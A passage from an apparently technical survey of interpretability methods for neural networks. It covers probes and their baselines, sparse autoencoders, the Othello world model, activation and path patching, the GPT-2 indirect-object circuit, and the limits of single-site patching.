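A harder test keeps only the underlying law and changes the task. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately without specifying the forces at work. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravity.

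A transformer was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. The test used solar systems that were not in the training data, so the network had not just stored orbits.

The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as

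F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest badly. They next fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses and distances to a very simple prediction method, and from its predictions the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

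### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one consequence of Newton's theory, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps between a few examples in one way and not another. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's laws will fill them with functions of mass, position and velocity. The inductive bias probe checks for such a tendency. (It is not a probe in the usual sense of a classifier that reads activations.) It is easiest to follow in the board game Othello, which the researchers used as a second example:

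1. Choose the theory to test, and say what counts as the "state" of an input. In Othello the input is a list of moves and the state is the board they lead to.
2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. Here, each board gets a 0 or a 1 at random, and all lists of moves that lead to the same board share its label.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
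4. Let every copy label the same new inputs. A random label has no right answer on an unseen board, so accuracy is not the point.
5. Compare the labels for pairs of inputs. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label from each copy, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

The last step yields two measures. If m(x) is the label a copy gives to input x, and φ(x) is the state of x, they are

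R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R is low if the network separates inputs that the theory treats as the same, and D is low if it merges inputs that the theory keeps apart. A network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R, so both measures are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

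A transformer trained on Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. It tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because it was trained only to predict moves, so it never needed to track the rest of the board.

For orbits, the answers are numbers instead of labels, so the researchers measured the distance between the network's predictions for each pair of inputs. They compared it with the distance between the predictions of a model that had the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

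### Objections to the orbit study

A list of positions isn't enough to calculate the force on a planet, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues took two steps to make the force test fairer. In the test with thousands of systems, they included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to work out the unknown constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both does reveal the masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula. The control still had an easier task, because it received the masses directly.

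The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the bad predictions. A search for a short formula will return one even when the numbers follow no simple rule, so finding five different formulas does not necessarily mean that the network used five different laws. One would also expect them if the network had no compact law of force.

In the study's Othello experiments, a low score on the probe didn't mean that the transformer had learned nothing it could reuse. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network that had never trained on Othello games. Training on moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board, yet the untrained network scored slightly higher on R and much higher on D. Across the five types of network they tried, though, better results on the probe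 tended to go with better results on new tasks.

In a small trial that raises another doubt, researchers gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had trained on large amounts of text about physics, so they probably knew Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied. Similarly, the orbit network might have contained usable information about forces that a short fine-tuning didn't draw out.

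Even so, the orbit study shows that the choice between memory and mechanism is too simple. What the network learned about orbits extends to solar systems outside its training data, so it is not a lookup table. But what it learned did not extend to forces, so by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard it is a shallower explanation of planetary motion than Newton's, much as Kepler's ellipses were.

### What a good score leaves open

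A model that passes one of these tests may still lack the procedure the researcher had in mind. A large enough set of heuristics can cover a changed task, just as the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found in language models cover much of ordinary arithmetic. Some changes also allow a shortcut. Wu and colleagues made logic problems contradict common sense by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could change the word back and solve a problem it had seen before.

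The training data may also have included the change. When Wu and colleagues swapped north and south in a task about locating objects, Google's PaLM-2 improved from 84% to 95%. They suggest that the training data already contained the changed rule, because some plotting software measures height downwards. Such overlap is more likely once a test is published. Apple's templates for changing names and numbers have been public since 2024, and a newer model may have trained on thousands of problems made from them.

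Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty. In 2026 AI systems proved results that had been open for years. They can't have retrieved those proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them. This is better evidence against pure recall than any score on an altered school problem, since it doesn't require guessing what the training data contained.

A new proof doesn't reveal how the system found it. The system might have worked out each step from general principles, or it might have produced thousands of candidate steps that resembled steps in published proofs and thrown away those that failed a check. The finished proof could be the same line for line either way. Most new proofs also rely on older theorems, which a system can recall from memory just as a mathematician does.

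## Reading information out of a model's activations

Researchers who can see inside a model often start with a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model carries the part of speech of each word. The researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences in which people have already marked the nouns, verbs and so on, and saves that layer's activations for each word as a list of numbers, h. The simplest probe computes a score for every part of speech,

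scores = Wh + b

and picks the highest. Training adjusts the numbers in W and b until the picks match the labels, while the model itself stays fixed. This probe is linear, because each score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. Some researchers use a small MLP instead, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

The probe's accuracy on new sentences measures how well that kind of classifier can predict the property from that layer. A high score might mean that the network computes the property and uses it, that the probe learned to compute the property itself, that the property is easy to predict from the input alone, or that the network encodes the property without using it.

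### Readable but unused

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives a simple example of a network retaining information it doesn't need. The network reads two strings of letters, each beginning with *a* or *b*, and decides whether they begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* doesn't affect the answer, but a probe could tell from the network's activations whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. Training had not pushed the network to discard this information. Networks with fewer spare activations retained less of it.

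Networks trained on real sentences can also hold information that doesn't help with their task, like the log file in the column program. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. Probes still distinguished past from present with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made lists of numbers that the networks started with for each word. When the networks started from random lists instead, accuracy fell to a little over 60%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

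### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, given activations that identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this:

1. Start from the real task, such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, and keep that label wherever the word appears. "Ran" might always be number 17.
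3. Train the same kind of probe on these random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, which gives it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points.

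*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe *could* have memorised the real task, not that it did.

Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 main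 probes still beat their controls.

### What the input gives away

Selectivity doesn't reveal how much of a property anyone could read straight from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach by themselves, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

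Earlier researchers reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation's text reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal those attributes, so the probe scores reveal little about the chatbot. Probes for whether a statement is true outperformed the text classifier. After training on comparisons of numbers, they classified statements about Spanish translations with 97% accuracy. The text classifier scored 49% on those statements, because wording that indicates whether a number comparison is true doesn't help with Spanish.

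An untrained network makes another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects false alarms from AI research in which standard methods, including some that match networks to algorithms, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Their standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

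The remedy it proposes is to test each finding against an explicit alternative. For a probe, a researcher can make 100 copies of the network with fresh random weights, train a probe on each, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (100 + 1)

The researchers applied this to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

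A random network still contains information, because it scrambles its input without destroying it. The probes on the random copies were therefore detecting real information that did not come from training. Other comparisons separate the sources of information further. In a small language model, the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that initially represent words, already predicted the location of named places with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 0.38, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones.

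### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for patterns without labels. They rest on the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons, and that only a few concepts are present at once. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, keeps only the k largest entries, and rebuilds x from those. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives one common form:

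z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Training makes the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry in z is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it. For example, one latent might activate on words about cooking.

Since there can be hundreds of thousands of latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions. To score a description, researchers check how well a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the latent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) generated and scored descriptions this way for a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and for copies with random weights. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained networks. Scores fell to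 near chance only when the researchers replaced a word's list of numbers with new random numbers each time the word appeared.

A high score therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, which is true even of a latent that responds only to the word "the". Latents from the random copies tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests something more abstract. The usual scores don't reflect this difference.

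### Removing a property

None of these baselines tests whether the network uses what a probe can read. For that, researchers have to intervene. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and measured the damage:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the part of each activation that the probe reads. If it reads along a single direction w of length 1, h becomes h − (w·h)w.
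3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the network finish its task with the altered activations.
5. As a control, delete the same number of random directions instead.

They tested the last layer of BERT, which predicts words:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
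|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations did far more harm than removing random directions, so BERT seems to rely on that information here. Probes could also easily detect where a phrase starts, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property affected BERT.

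The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing these relations took out 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random ruined word prediction almost as thoroughly. The phrase result is also limited, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and the method removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy by just under one percentage point.

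### The Othello network

A more demanding test changes the information and checks whether the output changes to match. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to Othello, in which a move flips every line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the lists of moves, without the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. This error rate rose only to 0.02% when they left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the network was not recalling whole games.

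Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The best MLP probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same probe on a random network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the linear probes' high error to the labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. Garg's floor, which is the accuracy possible from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all flips, supports this. For black and white, the floor is 80%, which is higher than the linear probe's 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the probe reaches 99%, so that probe must be reading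 the results of flips.

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then ran the rest of the network. If the altered board allowed eight moves, they compared those with the network's top eight and counted both wrong and missing moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, editing the activations cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise through legal play, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training led to them. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

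This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves, but it may also choose them in other ways. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the legal moves were often readable in an *earlier* layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. *MetaOthello* (2026) also acknowledges that editing at every layer may change the activations more than necessary. The edits may therefore fail the matching condition of Craver and colleagues, which requires activity in the range that natural inputs produce.

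Chess networks gave a different result. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 of them and used probes to read the board from their activations. An opponent then chose legal moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the networks chose their moves from that board, this should have led them into illegal replies. One network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 54% of games against this opponent, but in 67% against an opponent that moved at random. When networks with the largest training sets made an illegal move under this attack, the move was also illegal on the probe's board at least 80% of the time, so their activations contained information that could have prevented the mistake. These probes read only the last layer, though, and a network could have used the board in an earlier one.

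### Reasoning without words

Some recent language models, called latent reasoning models, reason without writing anything down. Before answering, they feed their own activations, known as latent thoughts, back in as the next input for several steps. When finding a route through a network of linked points, Coconut appeared to evaluate several routes at once and then choose the right one. When doing arithmetic, CODI appeared to store intermediate results in its latent thoughts.

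Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained both kinds of model, along with a control that followed Coconut's training but had fixed inputs in place of the fed-back activations. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its intermediate results were readable more often than CODI's. The researchers then removed the thoughts:

| Model | Routes, with thoughts | Routes, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
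|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the route task, the thoughts that looked like a search made no difference to the score. A model might still use its thoughts when it has them and another method when it doesn't, so Aswal and colleagues also tried activation patching. They gave the model a prompt with a different answer and restored only the thoughts from the original run. On the route task, this recovered almost nothing of the original answer. In arithmetic, it recovered more for Coconut and CODI than restoring the prompt's activations did. But thoughts can affect the answer without improving accuracy. A version of Coconut with a partly shuffled training schedule scored 30.8% in arithmetic with its thoughts and 39.1% without them.

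## Changing activations and measuring the effect

Aswal and colleagues tested latent thoughts by removing them (ablation) and by moving them from one run into another (activation patching). Researchers use these interventions on every kind of component. Most claims to have found a circuit, a subset of components and connections that produces a given behaviour, rely on one or both.

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network on an ordinary prompt, overwrites the component's output and measures how much the answer changes. The simplest replacement is zero, which deletes the component's term from the residual stream. But later components may depend on the usual size of that term, so removing it can disrupt them even if the component did nothing specific to the task. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over many prompts, which removes whatever varies between the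 prompts and keeps what they share. If a name should come next in every prompt, the average can still carry the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

### Patching from one run into another

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives something:

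1. In the clean run, the prompt is "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right next word is "John".
3. In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with its saved value from the clean run.

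The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The normalised patching effect is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3.6 in the clean run and −3.6 in the corrupted run, and patching one attention head raises it to −1.8. The patch closes 1.8/7.2 of the gap, so its effect is 0.25, although the model still answers "John". An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value.

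If a component raises the logits of both names equally, the logit difference stays the same, but the probability of "Mary" can rise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the logit of its wrong answer and so look helpful.

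Patching locates only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above repeat a name, so comparing them can show where the model represents *which* name is repeated. Finding the parts that detect repetition at all requires a corrupted prompt with three different names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) explains that patching only a learned part of an activation can also act through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

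### Sufficient and necessary

The patch above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. If the model then gives the right answer, the patched activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the model then gives a wrong answer, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the right one.

The two can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer using signals from A and B:

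| How C works | Restore only A, or only B, in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A, or only B, in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both signals | No effect | The answer breaks |
| C needs either signal | The answer returns | No effect |

Calling a component "sufficient" also means only that inserting its saved value produces the answer, not that the component computes the answer by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron brings back "Prize" even though the head stays corrupted, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output. Similarly, moving the looked-up entry for 37 + 48 into the table program's run on 31 + 42 makes it print 85, even though the program does no addition.

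*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore looks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

### Following a single path

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads the residual stream receives the change. Path patching sends the change to chosen receivers only, so it can distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that works through another head. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₁ and f₂, each of which adds its output to the running sum:

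y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own copy yields

y = x₁ + f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₃ + f₁(x₄))

If all four copies are the same, the output is unchanged. If only x₄ comes from another prompt, the change travels only along the path through f₁ and then f₂.

To test a claim that certain paths matter, the researcher feeds a different prompt into all the other paths and measures the average change in the output. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the average change when every path gets the different prompt.

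Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to study induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simple account, one head records which token came before each token, and a later head finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a small two-layer transformer, the paths in this account explained only 28% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%, so the simple account was incomplete rather than wrong.

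### The GPT-2 small circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model dates from 2022. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes the John and Mary sentence. It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Working backwards from the output with path patching, they found 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure:

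1. Duplicate Token Heads notice that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads pass this on to the final position, so that later heads pay less attention to "John". (The S stands for "subject".)
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Other heads support these, and two make the right answer less likely. To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that contain three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value.

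The circuit looks more like a procedure than a store of memorised sentences. Wang and colleagues filled their 15 templates with random names, and the Name Mover heads copy names in general. When they simulated a Name Mover attending to a name, that name was among the top five tokens in the head's output over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The procedure also suggests that the model should fail when both names have appeared twice, because looking for the repeated name no longer works. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the clauses raised the model's rate of preferring the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Mentioning John again instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

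They did not explain the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when they removed all MLPs after the first layer. The circuit also failed their hardest test, in which they removed some of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model. A complete circuit should still perform about as well as the model, but for some sets of heads, the circuit's logit difference and the model's were as much as 3.09 apart.

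### Causal scrubbing

A researcher can keep the right heads and still be wrong about what information they carry. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests both the choice of heads and the information they are thought to carry. The researcher states which features of the input each path depends on, then replaces each activation with its value on a different prompt that shares only those features. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should survive.

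In the "Nobel Peace" example, the path through the head should depend only on "Nobel", so the researcher can feed it a prompt with "Nobel" and a random second word. The direct path to the neuron gets a random first word followed by "Peace", and all other paths get random words. No part of the network now receives the complete phrase, but the model should still predict "Prize". If it doesn't, some path was carrying information that the hypothesis left out.

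The test is strict, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three Name Movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They identified eight of these heads and named them Backup Name Movers. They suspect that dropout caused the backups to form. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Backups can make a working part look dispensable, though they usually don't compensate fully for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study of the "Hydra effect" in which other components compensated for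 about 70% of the lost contribution.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model. Restoring one Name Mover in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29. They show that the two measurements always differ by an interaction term:

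noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction for this head is −2.28. The head ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising.

They also found that removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing only the circuit's 26. The other heads add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is removed they lower it by 1.08, shifting the model towards the wrong name. This makes it hard to give a head a fixed role. Even the label "backup" is doubtful for some of the eight heads given it, since three of the four that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working.

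### Scores that depend on the method

The 87% score comes from one way of doing the ablation. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other ways that seem equally reasonable. They replaced connections instead of whole heads, used values from single prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every position in the sentence. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the score for a particular sentence can be far from the 87% average.

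They traced part of the problem to the definition of the task. In a tiny hand-built network, one connection carried only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, while copying its value from another input leaves it intact. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. For the John and Mary sentence, zero ablation tests for everything needed to produce a name, while mean ablation tests only for what is needed to choose between names.

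The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one induction head had the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads when the corrupted prompt used three new names. When they only swapped the two names, the head dropped out of the top 26. A score therefore means little unless the researcher also states the ablation and the prompts, though these results don't show that the circuit is an illusion.

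### Tracing and editing

One use of patching is to find where a model stores a fact and then change it there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restored the original activations one region at a time. Restoring MLPs in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject, did the most to recover the original answer. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, but replaced the subject with another landmark instead of adding noise. With this change, the peak in recovery around layer 16 nearly disappeared.

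*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layers where tracing locates a fact do not predict which layers are best to edit. One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit at any of many layers can insert a new answer, wherever the old one came from. Similarly, someone could make the column program print 12 for 37 + 48 by adding a line just before the output, without changing the part that adds. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

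### The gradient shortcut

Patching needs a separate run for each component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. A network can compute this for all its components in a single backward pass. The estimate is

estimated effect = g · δ

where δ is the difference between a component's activations in the two runs and g is the gradient. This assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way. If the output were x², and a patch moved x from 1 to 3, the rate at the start would be 2. The estimate would be 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 9 − 1 = 8.

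Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the largest part of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component itself. Their correction adds a second-order term,

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the rates at which the gradient itself changes. In the x² example the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives the right answer. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. These are the average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects:

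| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary sentence | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, same task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A single step overshot badly in Pythia-410M, and no version helped much with facts. Even so, uncorrected attribution patching found 95% of the top 20 heads for the sentence task in GPT-2. It missed the head with the seventh-largest true effect, which it underestimated by a factor of 4.4. Attribution patching seems good enough for listing candidate heads, but a claim about any one head needs to be tested by actually patching it.

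### What patching one site at a time misses

If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, even an exact patch generally can't establish whether it would have the same effect after an earlier head had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one site (a single component) at a time has this limitation.

Let site A feed site B, and describe their outputs by single numbers, a and b, with clean values a₀ and b₀. Suppose the connection is affine, meaning that b follows a along a straight line:

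b = ma + c

Patching A moves a, and the network recomputes b, so every result lies on that line and b − ma − c = 0. Patching B changes b but leaves A alone, so a − a₀ = 0. Now consider the interaction

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

One factor is zero whenever the researcher patches only A, and the other is zero whenever the researcher patches only B, so the product is zero in every single-site experiment. Adding any multiple of it to an account of how the output depends on a and b does not change the predictions for those experiments.

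For example, let a₀ = 1 and b = 2a, so the clean value of b is 2. One hypothesis is that the output is a + b, and a rival is that it is a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a). Patching A to 3 makes b equal 6, and both formulas give 9. Patching B to 5 leaves a at 1, and both give 6. The formulas differ only when both sites are patched. With a = 3 and b = 5, the first gives 8 and the rival gives 6.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching leaves undetermined if the output can be any polynomial up to degree three. With two sites, the polynomial has ten coefficients. Varying one site while the other stays at its clean value reduces it to a cubic in one variable, which has four. The two cubics share their value at the clean point, so the experiments fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 combinations of coefficients and leave three of the ten dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients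 and the experiments fix 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These percentages are shares of the dimensions of the set of hypotheses, not probabilities that a published circuit is wrong.

The result is exact only for affine connections. If the connection between the sites normalises its input, the simplest undetectable polynomial has degree five. If the connection uses a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial is completely undetectable.

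Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. Because the real connections did not follow exact lines, any cubic difference between hypotheses had some effect under single-site patching, but the evidence this gave about the interaction was usually weak. In 171 runs, the interaction's mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together than when they patched one. In 180, this advantage was greater than for 95% of randomly chosen polynomials. They caution that they planned this analysis after inspecting the data, that many runs share prompts, and that reducing a layer's output to one number can hide interactions.

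### Testing two heads together

A large blind spot doesn't mean that anything is hiding in it. To check, Kadu and colleagues returned to the GPT-2 small circuit and asked whether a Name Mover's effect changes when an S-Inhibition Head changes. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-Inhibition Head's output is u and the Name Mover's is v, with 0 for a clean output. They measured

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

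The first bracket is the Name Mover's effect after the S-Inhibition Head has changed, and the second is its effect as an ordinary patch measures it. If the two effects are equal, T is zero. Single-site patching doesn't measure the first effect, because the Name Mover recomputes its output when the S-Inhibition Head changes. The researchers therefore set that output to the value they wanted.

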